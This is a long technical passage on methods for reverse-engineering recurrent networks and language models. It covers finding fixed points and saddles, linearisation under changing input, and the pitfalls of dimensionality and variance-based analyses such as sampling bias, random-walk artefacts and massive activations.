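Although both eigenvalues are 0.5, a displacement can grow before it shrinks. The displacement (0, 1) becomes (10, 0.5), then (10, 0.25), then (7.5, 0.125), and takes eight steps to shrink below its original length. A network could use this temporary growth to compute something, and the eigenvalues would not reveal it. Singular values, which measure how far a matrix can stretch a vector in one application, do reveal it, and matrix-free methods can compute the largest of those too. A few singular values may not be enough, however. Hazelden and colleagues found that their propagator was high-rank both before and after training, so a short list of its modes would have been a poor summary.

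### How many fixed points there are

A flip-flop network that stores $N$ bits needs $2^N$ stable states. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) reports the expected eight for three bits, with very similar solutions in every architecture it compared. A 20-bit network would need 1,048,576. About 10.5 million pairs of these states differ by one bit, and the 3-bit case suggests that each pair has at least one saddle between its two states.

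Random starts find such points slowly. If each start were equally likely to lead to any of the stable states, finding all eight would take about 22 starts on average, and finding all the stable states of the 20-bit network would take about 15 million. States with small basins of attraction would raise these numbers. Working out what the saddles do takes even more computation. In the 2019 study, the researchers nudged the state away from each fixed point 100 times and recorded where it went. Doing the same for 10 million saddles would take a billion simulations.

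Networks with random weights can be far worse. Stubenrauch, Keup and colleagues (2022), in *The Distribution of Unstable Fixed Points in Chaotic Neural Networks*, analysed a standard model in which each weight comes from a normal distribution with variance $g^2/n$. Without external input, the model becomes chaotic when $g$ exceeds 1, and the expected number of fixed points then grows as

$$N_{\text{fp}} \sim e^{cn}$$

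where the rate $c$ depends on $g$. In a single 100-unit network with $g = 4$, they ran a root-finding program from new random starts until it almost stopped turning up new fixed points, by which time it had found about 40,000. That corresponds to $c \approx 0.106$. If the same rate held exactly, a 200-unit network would have 1.6 billion fixed points and a 1,000-unit network about $10^{46}$.

In large networks of this kind, all the fixed points are unstable. Stubenrauch and colleagues showed that the fixed points lie close to a sphere around the origin, while the trajectories lie close to a larger one. As $n$ grows, the two shells become thinner and stop overlapping. Nearby fixed points still partly attract the trajectory as it passes, but an analyst can't assume that the states a network visits lie right next to its fixed points.

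Trained networks aren't random. Hazelden and colleagues started some of their networks in the chaotic regime, and training quickly damped the chaos. So we shouldn't expect $10^{46}$ fixed points in a trained 1,000-unit network. But the figure shows that width alone doesn't keep the number of fixed points manageable, so an analyst who relies on a short list needs some evidence that training made the list short.

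It may also be unnecessary to find every fixed point. If a 20-bit network stored its bits independently, describing it as twenty separate two-state memories would explain it completely, and a few thousand well-chosen transitions would test that explanation. But the sample has to be representative, and the uneven spread of saddles in Sussillo and Barak's 3-bit network would have been hard to guess from the task.

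The number of starting points varies widely in recent work. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo used 10,000 visited states for their sentiment networks. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) describes a search from 1,000. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) used six for each of two rhythms: the rhythm's average state and five copies of it with small random changes. Six starting points so close together can show whether there is a fixed point near the middle of a rhythm, which seems to have been the aim, but they are little use for finding the network's other fixed points.

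### Saddles and directional fibres

A network left to run doesn't settle at a saddle. Chen, Vedovati and colleagues (2025) point out in *Comparing Dynamical Models Through Diffeomorphic Vector Field Alignment* that the states that converge to a saddle form a set of measure zero, so a randomly chosen starting state has zero probability of being one of them. Even if the network is deliberately started in one of these states, rounding error will push it away from the saddle. If the saddle has one unstable direction with eigenvalue 1.1 and rounding error displaces the state along it by $10^{-7}$, the linear approximation gives a displacement of 1 after about 170 steps. Running time backwards doesn't help, because the saddle's stable directions become unstable.

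This argument holds for networks of any width. One unstable direction is enough to push the state away from the fixed point, even if the other 999 or 999,999 directions all attract it.

Minimising $q$ avoids the problem, but each run finds only one nearby minimum, which may be a slow point. Katz and Reggia (2016), in *Identifying Fixed Points in Recurrent Neural Networks using Directional Fibers*, describe a different approach. Write $f(v) = F(v) - v$ for the step the network takes from state $v$, and choose any direction $c$. The directional fibre of $c$ is the set of states from which the network moves parallel to $c$, forwards or backwards:

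$$f(v) = \alpha c$$

For $n$ units, this is $n$ equations in $n + 1$ unknowns (the entries of $v$ and the number $\alpha$), so the solutions normally form a curve. Fixed points are the points on the curve where $\alpha = 0$. The analyst can therefore follow the curve and note every point where $\alpha$ passes through zero, whether or not that point is stable.

Sussillo and Barak's two-variable system makes a good example. Its second equation is $\dot{x}_2 = x_1/2 - x_2$. If $c$ points along the first axis, the fibre consists of all states where $\dot{x}_2 = 0$, which is the straight line $x_2 = x_1/2$. On that line, the first equation becomes

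$$\alpha = \dot{x}_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,x_1\,(1 - x_1^2)$$

which is zero at $x_1 = -1$, 0 and 1. A single walk finds both attractors and the saddle between them.

In a real network the fibre bends, so the program takes a short step along the tangent and then uses Newton's method to get back onto the fibre. Katz and Reggia proved how long a step can be without risk of jumping to a different part of the fibre, provided the weight matrix is invertible.

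The tests used networks of 10 to 64 units. On one 64-unit network, the fibre method found 694 fixed points that the standard search missed, and the standard search found 476 that the fibre method missed. The network therefore had at least 1,170 fixed points, and neither method found them all. Every fixed point lies on every fibre, since $\alpha = 0$ satisfies the equation whatever $c$ is. The 476 points that the fibre method missed must therefore have been on separate pieces of the fibre, or further along it than the program went.

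This is a reason to run both methods on trained networks and compare the results, at least when $n$ is small. Each step along a fibre involves solving a system of $n + 1$ linear equations and computing a smallest singular value, each of which takes about $n^3$ operations by the usual methods. Going from 64 units to 4,096 multiplies the operations per step by 262,144, and a longer curve would also need more steps. Matrix-free solvers might reduce the computation, but the guarantee on the step length depends on the smallest singular value.

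Even counting fixed points takes care, because rounding means the computed value of $f(v)$ is rarely exactly zero at a true fixed point. Katz and Reggia worked out how large the rounding error could be at each point, rejected points whose step was larger than that, and treated two points as the same if no unit differed by more than $2^{-21}$. In the 64-unit network, at most 86 rejected points were in doubt, too few to explain the 218-point difference between 694 and 476.

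Many studies use a fixed cut-off for $q$ instead, but its meaning changes with width. Under the sentiment study's cut-off of $10^{-8}$ for the average over units, a point that just passes moves by about 0.001 per step in total in a 128-unit network and by 0.1 in a million-unit network. If all that movement were along the one direction that stores the answer, the point would not be slow in any useful sense. The rhythm-switching study summed over units and accepted points below $10^{-10}$, which can be too strict for a wide network. With a million units and 32-bit arithmetic, rounding errors of around $5 \times 10^{-8}$ per unit would alone contribute $2.5 \times 10^{-9}$ to the sum, so even a true fixed point could fail. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* requires that the state move orders of magnitude more slowly than in normal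 operation, which seems a better rule for wide networks.

### Exact methods for piecewise-linear networks

Fixed points can be found exactly in networks that use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Once we assume which units are positive, the update becomes linear, and finding its fixed point means solving $n$ linear equations, where $n$ is the number of units. The solution is a fixed point of the network only if its signs match the assumed pattern. The difficulty is that $n$ units have $2^n$ possible patterns: 1,024 for 10 units, about a million for 20 and $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ for 100.

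Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues (2023), in *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training*, introduced an algorithm called SCYFI that avoids trying them all. It guesses a pattern and solves the equations. If the signs of the solution don't match the guess, it takes those signs as the next guess. Consider a single unit with the update

$$z_t = 0.5\,z_{t-1} - \max(z_{t-1}, 0) + 1$$

If we guess that $z$ is negative, the equation becomes $z = 0.5z + 1$. Its solution is 2, which is positive, so the guess was wrong. If we then guess that $z$ is positive, the equation becomes $z = -0.5z + 1$, and its solution, ⅔, matches the guess. After finding a fixed point or failing too many times, SCYFI starts again from a new random pattern. It can also find cycles, in which the network returns to the same state after $k$ steps. An exhaustive search for these would have to try about $2^{nk}$ combinations.

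In two-unit networks, the number of patterns SCYFI tried before finding a cycle grew about linearly with the cycle's length. To test the effect of width, Eisenmann and colleagues built networks with one known fixed point. The number of patterns tried depended on the eigenvalues, but for eigenvalues they considered reasonable, it grew polynomially or even sublinearly with the number of units. They also analysed a network fitted to recordings from a rodent's cortical neuron. The network had six state variables, 20 hidden units and $2^{20}$ linear regions, and SCYFI found a stable 39-step cycle in it that corresponded to the neuron's spiking.

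Eisenmann and colleagues proved that SCYFI converges in at most linear time, but only under conditions that require the norms of the network's two weight matrices to add up to less than 1. In such a network, every step brings any two states closer together, so there is exactly one fixed point, it is stable, and running the network would find it. The proof doesn't cover networks with several memories and saddles between them, where a search algorithm is most useful. Eisenmann and colleagues also acknowledge that no one has complete lists of fixed points for big networks to check the algorithm against.

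Pals, Sağtekin and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data*, obtained a real guarantee by restricting the network further. If the weight matrix has rank $R$, the recurrent activity stays in an $R$-dimensional subspace. For $R = 2$ that is a plane, and each unit's threshold (the boundary between off and on) is a line across it. Three lines cut a plane into at most seven pieces, so of the eight on-off patterns of three units, at least one never occurs. In general, $n$ units divide the subspace into at most

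$$\sum_{r=0}^{R} \binom{n}{r}$$

regions, which for a fixed rank grows as $n^R$. An analyst who solves $R$ linear equations for each region finds every fixed point, with certainty.

At rank 2, the sum is $1 + n + n(n-1)/2$. That gives 8,257 regions for 128 units, compared with $2^{128} \approx 3.4 \times 10^{38}$ patterns. For 4,096 units it gives 8,390,657 regions, while the number of patterns has over 1,200 digits. An ordinary computer can easily solve 8.4 million pairs of equations in two unknowns, so network width is hardly an obstacle at rank 2.

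The number of regions grows quickly with rank. At rank 10, the same sum gives about $2.5 \times 10^{14}$ regions for 128 units and $3.6 \times 10^{29}$ for 4,096. Pals and colleagues acknowledge that their method may need too much computation at moderate rank. They suggest using their result to narrow down the patterns that SCYFI searches, though this adds some computation at the start.

They compared the two methods on a rank-2 network that had learned to remember an angle and had 17 fixed points arranged roughly in a ring. When both methods solved the same number of linear systems, SCYFI generally missed some of the 17. SCYFI's speed depends on the dynamics, so it can be faster in other cases, but in some of their experiments it didn't converge in the time available.

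Neither method applies directly to the sentiment networks, whose tanh and gating functions are curved. An analyst could approximate those curves with straight pieces, but each extra piece adds regions, and the result would be exact only for the approximation. Low rank is a condition that designers impose, as discussed in the section on size. For a trained network of full rank, an analyst would first have to show that a low-rank copy behaves the same way.

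### When the input keeps changing

A list of fixed points holds only for one constant input, which was zero in the sentiment study, so even a complete list may be the wrong one. *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space* (2024) takes a similar approach to networks that sort users' requests into seven categories. It lists stable points and saddles with one or two unstable directions, then examines how the words of a request change the behaviour around them.

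This makes sense for the flip-flop task, where the input is zero most of the time. It also works when the input is constant throughout a trial, as in the sine-wave task. In language tasks, the input is neither mostly zero nor constant.

The fixed points of the two-unit tally network depend on which input is held constant. With zero input, the network has a line of fixed points. With a constant input of +1, it has none, because a fixed point would need $b = a$ and therefore $a = a + 1$. The line attractor found with zero input is the useful result here because a good word has the same effect wherever the state is on the line. In a network where one word changes the effect of the next, a zero-input analysis can leave out most of the network's behaviour.

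A language model with a vocabulary of 160,000 tokens has 160,000 different updates, one for each token, and each update has its own fixed points. The model may apply any given update for only one step before switching to another. Finding all these fixed points would take a lot of computation, and it isn't clear how they would be useful.

Linearising around a reference state $h^*$ and a reference input $x^*$ gives

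$$h_t - h^* \approx J\,(h_{t-1} - h^*) + J^{\text{inp}}\,(x_t - x^*)$$

which is accurate when both displacements are small. A real word may be far from $x^* = 0$. For a single unit with $h_t = \tanh(h_{t-1} + x_t)$ that starts at 0, the linear formula predicts 0.1 for an input of 0.1, and the true value is 0.0997. For an input of 2 it predicts 2, and the true value is 0.96.

The formula also doesn't specify which fixed point to use. The standard search returns an unordered collection, and most analysts choose the point nearest to the current state. That choice becomes less reliable in wide networks if the states spread over many directions. The distance between two random points with independent, normally distributed coordinates varies by about 6% in 128 dimensions, but by only 0.07% in a million, so the nearest fixed point may be hardly any nearer than the others. Wide networks don't have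 this problem if their states stay close to a plane or a line.

*Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* proposes learning the choice. A second, small network, the expansion network $E$, takes the current state and returns the point to linearise around. The linear system then runs on its own state $a_t$:

$$e_t = E(a_{t-1}), \qquad a_t - e_t = J(e_t)\,(a_{t-1} - e_t) + J^{\text{inp}}(e_t)\,(x_t - x^*)$$

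The original network and the expansion network train together. Both the original network and the linear system are trained to do the task, with two added penalties. One penalises any movement of $e_t$ under the original update, so that $e_t$ becomes a fixed or slow point, and the other penalises differences between $a_t$ and the original network's state. After training, the expansion network provides an expansion point for every state, so no separate search is needed.

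The researchers tried this on a 100-unit GRU with the 3-bit memory task and on a 128-unit vanilla network that had to add up one of two noisy signals, depending on context. They also built it into a larger model of recordings from 202 monkey neurons. On the two artificial tasks, they compared it with ordinary linearisation around the nearest fixed point. The ordinary method was given the true previous state at every step, because its errors otherwise built up until the trajectory diverged. The new system ran whole trials without that help and still had much smaller errors.

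Some of this improvement came from changing the network. On the memory task, joint training led to a different arrangement of fixed points from the one an ordinary GRU learns, even when it started from an ordinary GRU's weights. On the other two tasks, the arrangement changed little. Someone building a new model may welcome a simpler network, but an accurate account of a retrained network may not apply to the original, which matters if the goal is to understand an existing model.

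The linear system can avoid forming the full Jacobian because it needs only the Jacobian's product with one vector. But the expansion network had two layers as wide as the state, which would add about 2 trillion weights for a million units, and the large model would have to be retrained. The reference input $x^*$ was also still zero or a constant context signal, so the method determines which state to expand around but does not solve the problem of changing input.

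Chen and colleagues look for saddles in a large system by starting with a small system whose saddles they already know. Their method, DFORM, learns a smooth, invertible change of coordinates $\varphi$ that makes the large system's motion match that of this template. It compares the directions in which the transformed system and the template move at each sampled state, and adjusts $\varphi$ to reduce the angle between them. When the template has fewer dimensions, the comparison uses only the first few coordinates of the transformed system. If the match is good, the analyst can find the large system's saddle by mapping the template's saddle back through $\varphi^{-1}$, even if no trajectory comes near it.

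Experiments tested DFORM on systems whose structure was known in advance. One experiment combined a two-dimensional system, which had two stable points and two saddles on a circle, with a 16-dimensional recurrent network, then mixed all 18 dimensions with a random rotation. DFORM closely recovered the positions of both kinds of point. Another 18-dimensional system contained a hidden saddle cycle, a loop that attracts along some directions and repels along others. Plots of simulated trajectories showed no obvious structure, but DFORM found the loop after about 1,000 batches of 32 samples. Finding a saddle cycle is harder than finding a saddle point, because the search for fixed points doesn't apply to a cycle whose period is unknown.

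Chen and colleagues also applied DFORM to 30 models of human brain activity with 100 units each, using a stable cycle as the template. Models in which simulations had shown such a cycle scored high, and most of the others scored below about 0.8 out of a maximum of 1. But some models without a stable cycle also scored high, so a high score doesn't prove that a model has one. The largest networks they tested, with up to 128 dimensions, were for the simpler problem of matching two systems of equal size with a linear change of coordinates.

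For systems with more than 10 dimensions, the full DFORM method has $9n^2 + 6n$ parameters, which is 90,600 for 100 units, 151 million for 4,096 and 9 trillion for a million. Restricting $\varphi$ to a linear map would cut this to about $n^2$, still a trillion at the largest size. The analyst also has to think of the right template. This is easy for a decision between two options, where theory suggests a saddle between two attractors, but there is no obvious template for continuing an arbitrary text. By default, DFORM ignores how fast the states move, so it needs a different setting to identify slow points. It can handle inputs that stay constant for a while, but Chen and colleagues were still working on inputs that vary over time.

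## Low-dimensional pictures of high-dimensional states

Linearising around the nearest fixed point makes sense in a wide network only if the states stay close to a line or a plane. Many of the classic results depend on the same condition. The sentiment networks were easy to interpret because two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variance in their states. The usual methods for counting the directions that a network's states occupy can give badly wrong answers when the network is wide.

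### Counting dimensions

PCA works from the covariance matrix of the saved states, an $n$-by-$n$ table of how much each pair of units varies together. The eigenvectors of this matrix are the principal components, and each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the variance along one of them. (These are different from the eigenvalues of the Jacobian, which describe how states change.) The participation ratio condenses the whole list into one number:

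$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

If $D$ components have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is $D$. For variances of 8, 1 and 1, it is $10^2/66 \approx 1.5$, because one component has most of the variance. Adding a fourth component with a variance of 0.01 barely changes the ratio. From here on, "effective dimension" means this ratio.

Some researchers instead count the components needed to reach 90% or 95% of the variance, which can give a very different answer. Suppose one component holds half the variance and 1,000 others share the rest equally. The participation ratio is about 4, but it takes 901 components to reach 95%. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which keeping as many leading components as the participation ratio typically captured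 70–80% of the variance. In this example, the first four capture just over 50%. Dimensionality estimates from two studies are therefore comparable only if both used the same measure.

### Compression and expansion in small networks

Farrell, Recanatesi and colleagues (2019) found that training raises or lowers the dimension of a network's states to suit the task, depending on the network's dynamics before training (*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn Robust Representations by Dynamically Balancing Compression and Expansion*). A journal version, *Gradient-based learning drives robust representations in recurrent neural networks*, appeared in 2022. Farrell's doctoral thesis (2020), *Revealing structure in trained neural networks through dimensionality-based methods*, has the fullest account of the experiments.

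The networks had 200 tanh units. Each input was a point from one of 60 clusters, and each cluster was randomly assigned to one of two classes. The network received the point for one step, ran for nine more without input, and then had to output the class. Some networks started at the edge of chaos, and others started strongly chaotic, so small differences between their states grew quickly.

When the clusters were scattered over all 200 dimensions, a flat boundary could separate the classes from the start. Both kinds of network reached perfect test accuracy, and both sharply reduced the dimension of their states by the time they answered. This reduction seems to have helped with generalisation. When Farrell fitted a linear classifier to the states from 80% of the clusters and tested it on the other 20%, it generalised poorly before the network was trained and perfectly afterwards.

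The second set of clusters lay in a plane, with the classes so mixed that no straight line could separate them. The strongly chaotic networks increased the dimension until about step 7, then reduced it by step 10, and classified almost perfectly. Networks from the edge of chaos increased it much less and made more mistakes. In a harder version, the two input numbers reached only two of the 200 units. The chaotic networks still classified almost perfectly, but without reducing the dimension at the end, while the median accuracy of the edge-of-chaos networks stayed at about 75%.

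In the task with clusters in a plane, doubling the learning rate could strongly inhibit the expansion, and halving it made the later compression much weaker. This sensitivity complicates any test of width, because wide networks need small learning rates. A researcher who widened the network and lowered the learning rate to match might see less compression and wrongly attribute it to width.

Horoi, Lajoie and Wolf (2019), in *Internal representation dynamics and geometry in recurrent neural networks*, found that the number of components needed for 90% of the variance also grew and then shrank over the input sequence in a 200-unit tanh network. The network read images of handwritten digits one row at a time, with 28 rows of 28 pixels per image. After 30 passes through the training data, it classified just over 93% of test images correctly.

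They also drew the states with t-SNE, a method that places similar states close together on a flat map. By the fourth row, the states had already begun to form clusters that matched the digits. The readout couldn't yet use this information, though, and the map gave no indication of when it could. Accuracy was far lower when the sequence stopped after a few rows than when the same rows were followed by blank ones. Adding blank rows after a complete image also made accuracy fall sharply.

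### Does low dimension come from the task or the network?

Both classification tasks had few possible answers, which could keep the dimension low. A later section covers how dimension depends on the number of classes. The network's design or training could also keep the dimension low. Hazelden and colleagues investigated this with 500 networks that had to remember a position on a circle through a blank period and then reproduce it.

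The starting weights came from a distribution with variance $g^2/n$, with $g$ varied from 0 to 3. Before training, the activity settled to a single point when $g$ was small and was chaotic when $g$ was large. In one untrained network with $g = 2.33$, around 40 components accounted for 95% of the variance. Training typically led to a low-dimensional ring of fixed points whatever the value of $g$, although networks with larger $g$ kept somewhat more dimensions.

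To explain this, Hazelden and colleagues split the effect of one training step on the network's activity into three operations:

$$\delta z = -\,\mathcal{P}\,\mathcal{K}\,\mathcal{P}^{*}(\text{Err})$$

The rightmost operator, $\mathcal{P}^{*}$, carries the output errors back through time. The parameter operator $\mathcal{K}$ converts these errors into a weight change, and then into the push that this change gives the state at each moment. The propagator $\mathcal{P}$, the high-rank operator from the previous section, carries those pushes forward. By contrast, the parameter operator had an effective rank (by the 95% count) of only about 7, even at $g = 3$, which limited how many directions a training step could change the activity in.

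A change $\delta W$ in the recurrent weights affects the state only by multiplying existing activity, as $\delta W\,\sigma(z)$. If that activity consists of a few patterns over time, this term can only be a mixture of the same patterns. Hazelden and colleagues proved that for a vanilla network, the effective rank of $\mathcal{K}$ can't exceed the effective dimension of the inputs plus that of the activity. For example, if the inputs have an effective dimension of 3 and the activity has 10, the effective rank is at most 13.

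Hazelden and colleagues conclude that low dimension comes from the structure of the network as well as the nature of the task. But the task can still play a large role under the bound. The remembered position was two numbers, and in one network they examined closely, the parameter operator had four main modes before training, which directly reflected the task's inputs. Text varies in far more ways, so the same bound may hardly restrict a language model. Hazelden and colleagues list the simplicity of their tasks as a limitation.

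Recurrence and a simple task don't guarantee a low-dimensional state either. *LASER* (2026) describes a method for compressing the activity of a model that applies the same network repeatedly to find paths through 11-by-11 mazes, using a vocabulary of five tokens and with one correct answer per maze. The method could compress a 3,072-dimensional intermediate layer into 128 directions, but for the 512-dimensional hidden state it automatically raised the number of directions back towards 512.

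### Too few samples

The participation ratio has a serious bias when the number of saved states is not much larger than the number of dimensions they occupy. It is easiest to see if the ratio is written in terms of pairs of states. For states with the mean subtracted,

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\text{average of } |h|^2\right)^2}{\text{average of } (h \cdot h')^2}$$

where $h$ and $h'$ are two independently chosen states. Take $n$ independent Gaussian units, each with variance 1. The top is $n^2$, the bottom is $n$, and the ratio is $n$, as it should be.

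With $P$ saved states, the standard calculation averages the bottom over all $P^2$ pairs, which include each state paired with itself. Those self-pairs contribute about $n^2$ each instead of $n$. They make up a fraction $1/P$ of the pairs, so the bottom becomes roughly $n + n^2/P$ and the measured ratio becomes

$$\text{PR}_{\text{measured}} \approx \frac{n^2}{n + n^2/P} = \frac{nP}{n+P}$$

| Units (true dimension) | Samples | Measured dimension |
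|---|---|---|
| 128 | 512 | 102 |
| 128 | 10,000 | 126 |
| 4,096 | 512 | 455 |
| 4,096 | 10,000 | 2,906 |
| 4,096 | 36,864 | 3,686 |

Both networks use every dimension they have, but with 512 samples from each, the small one would appear to use 80% of its dimensions and the large one 11%. A researcher could wrongly conclude from this difference that wide networks compress their states. Estimating the dimensionality to within 10% of its true value takes nine samples per unit.

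The bias matters much less when the true dimension is low. States that occupy 10 dimensions equally would have a measured dimension of 9.8 with 512 samples, however wide the network. A measured dimension far below the number of samples is therefore fairly safe from this error, but one close to the number of samples is uninformative.

Chun and colleagues derived a more general law for the case where the researcher also sees only some of the units:

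$$\frac{1}{\text{PR}_{\text{measured}}} \approx \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{Q} + \frac{1}{\gamma}$$

Here $Q$ is the number of recorded units and $\gamma$ is the dimension we would measure with unlimited units and inputs. Neuroscientists need the middle term because they can record only a fraction of the neurons in a brain region. In an artificial network we can record every unit, so we only need to correct for the limited number of inputs.

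Their corrected estimator leaves out the self-pairs, along with the similar repeats that arise from subtracting the mean and from sampling units. On artificial data with a true dimension of 50, it gave estimates close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes. They also tested it on Llama 3, a language model with 4,096 values per layer, using 483 sentences in each of nine languages. The ordinary estimate from a tenth of the sentences was much too low, though it rose and fell across the layers in roughly the right way. The corrected estimate hardly changed with the number of sentences. Nobody knows the true dimension for Llama 3, so this test shows that the estimate is stable but not that it is correct.

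The correction works when the inputs are independent draws from the population. Successive states in one text are not independent, because each is computed from the one before, and a thousand states from one review may be equivalent to only a handful of independent draws. Chun and colleagues avoided this problem by taking one state per sentence, at the last token. The correction can't make up for kinds of text missing from the sample, but it can reweight the inputs if the analyst knows how the sample differs from the population.

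A correction also becomes sensitive to small changes in the measured ratio when there are few samples. With 512 samples, solving the simple formula for $n$ gives a true dimension of 3,716 if the measured ratio is 450, and 4,529 if it is 460. The correction is computationally practical because its running time grows with the numbers of samples and units in the same way as that of the ordinary estimate.

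### Smooth curves from random walks

Time order creates another problem, which no number of units will cure. Imagine a state in a very wide network that takes an independent random step at each moment. It has no preferred direction, and nearly every step is perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that PCA nevertheless finds most of the variance in a few components. For a long walk in far more dimensions than it has steps, the share of component $k$ is

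$$\rho_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}$$

The first component holds 61% of the variance, the second 15% and the third 7%, and the first 12 together hold about 95%. The participation ratio is $1/\sum_k \rho_k^2 = 2.5$, even if the network has a million units.

The plots also look orderly. Over a walk of $T$ steps, the position along component $k$ follows $\cos(\pi k t/T)$, so plotting the first component against the second gives a smooth parabola. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched these curves closely. The plots are orderly because states close in time are also close in space. The beginning and end of the walk lie far apart, and the first component captures that separation.

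Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein studied how a network's weights move during training. In ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million parameters, the variances resembled those of a random walk with a steady drift. But the proof covers any sequence of vectors that meets its conditions, including hidden states. Over 1,000 steps, a 10,000-unit network meets them, but a 100-unit network doesn't because it has fewer dimensions than steps. Widening a network can therefore make its plots look cleaner for reasons unrelated to the task.

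The effect weakens if the state is pulled back towards a centre, as happens in the decaying modes of a recurrent network. A pull of strength $\alpha$ multiplies the state by $1-\alpha$ before each random step. The path behaves like a free random walk for roughly $1/\alpha$ steps. After that, it keeps moving but stays at a nearly constant distance from the centre, and the variance spreads over more components. The effect is strongest when the network's memory is long compared with the sequence.

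Many language models also produce a path of this general kind from layer to layer, because each layer adds its output to the values it receives from the layer before. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) reports smooth, curving paths through the layers of a language model. It plots them with an autoencoder, a network trained to compress each state to two numbers and then reconstruct it. The random-walk proof covers PCA but not autoencoders, so these curves may reflect something the model does, though their smoothness is only weak evidence of that.

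A simple control is to randomly flip the sign of each step in the real trajectory, add the steps up again and repeat the plot. If the new plot has much the same shape and shares of variance, the original shows little more than that the state changes gradually. The evidence from the sentiment networks is stronger, because unrelated random walks would not consistently place positive and negative reviews at opposite ends of a line.

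### A few very large activations

Ordinary language models, like the hybrid models described earlier, have some very large internal values, sometimes thousands of times larger than the rest. These values usually appear at particular tokens, often the first. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* summarises earlier findings that their size hardly depends on the text's content and that they work much like a built-in constant. They still add variance because they appear at only some tokens.

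Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved that one such token is enough to make a whole set of states look compressed. Let $M$ be the squared length of the large state, $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, and $\alpha$ (between 0 and 1) a measure of how closely the others line up with it. The largest singular value $\sigma_1$ of the table of states then satisfies

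$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R$$

Suppose the first token's state has length 1,000 and another 1,000 tokens each have a state of length 10. Then $M$ is 1,000,000 and $R$ is 100,000, so a single direction accounts for at least 90.9% of the total, even if the other 1,000 states all point in different directions.

The effect showed up in models with 410 million to 120 billion parameters. To test the cause, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the contribution that creates the large value at the first token of Llama 3 8B. Without it, an entropy measure of how widely the states spread stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits in the middle layers, instead of falling to 0.02.

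This may explain an apparent conflict with the Llama 3 measurements by Chun and colleagues, in which the dimension rose towards the middle layers. They used only the last token of each sentence, so their data excluded the large first token.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that the first principal component held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models with up to 70 billion parameters. If its share is 97%, the participation ratio can't exceed $1/0.97^2 \approx 1.06$, even if the other 3% is spread evenly over 4,095 directions. An analyst relying on this ratio would report a one-dimensional state and miss nearly everything the model keeps about the text.

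Leaving out the first token sometimes helps. It cut the first component's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share was still 99.7%. Subtracting the first component and analysing the remainder works for both models, but it shouldn't be done automatically. In the sentiment networks, the main direction of variation was the line attractor, so subtracting it would have removed the structure that mattered. The analyst has to check whether a few tokens or entries produce the dominant component, and report results with and without it.

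The same large values inflate the scores of methods that rebuild the state from simpler parts. Delisle and Tan studied sparse autoencoders, which try to reconstruct each state from a small number of learned directions. If the first component's share of the variance is $w_1$ and the method reproduces that component almost perfectly, then

$$\frac{\text{unexplained share outside the first component}}{\text{unexplained share overall}} \approx \frac{1}{1-w_1}$$

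For Qwen-2.5-7B this factor was about 890. The autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but only 67% of the variance outside the first component. As with cosine similarity, researchers saw little sign of this problem in small vanilla networks.

### Directions with little variance

Even without extreme values, the variance along a direction is a poor guide to its role in the computation. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe a small feedforward network trained to report two features of its input, an easy one (a linear function) and a hard one (a highly nonlinear function). The network learned both perfectly, and its final layer used both in the same way, to give yes-or-no answers. Yet in the layer before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%. A plot of the leading components showed clear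 clusters for the easy feature and almost no trace of the hard one.

Part of the reason is that networks tend to learn easy features first and then represent them more strongly. Training on the hard feature first narrowed this gap. A nonlinear feature can also be computed in several ways that produce different internal patterns, so its variance is spread across those patterns. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), which reports the original experiments, warns that the most interesting signals may lie in the components that such analyses neglect. In the sentiment GRU, for example, the handling of "not" didn't appear in the first two components.

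A PCA plot could leave out the directions that determine a recurrent network's output, because the output may depend on directions in which activity varies little. *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks* distinguishes "aligned" networks, whose readout lies along the directions of greatest variance, from "oblique" ones, whose readout lies at a steep angle to them. The size of the readout weights before training controls which kind develops. Oblique networks suppress noise along their output directions, and only recurrent networks develop this arrangement.

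In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) found that 2 of the 768 directions in the language model GPT-2 held 90% of the variance after an early layer. Salfati kept only the leading directions in the middle layers and measured perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Directions kept | Variance kept | Perplexity |
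|---|---|---|
| 768 (all) | 100% | 47 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |

A projection that keeps 99.9% of the variance thus triples the perplexity. In Mistral 7B, Salfati found only a 4% overlap between the 128 directions of greatest variance and the 128 that best predicted the model's final layer. Two random sets of 128 directions out of 4,096 would overlap by about 3% on a common measure, so the high-variance directions matched the predictive ones hardly better than random directions would.

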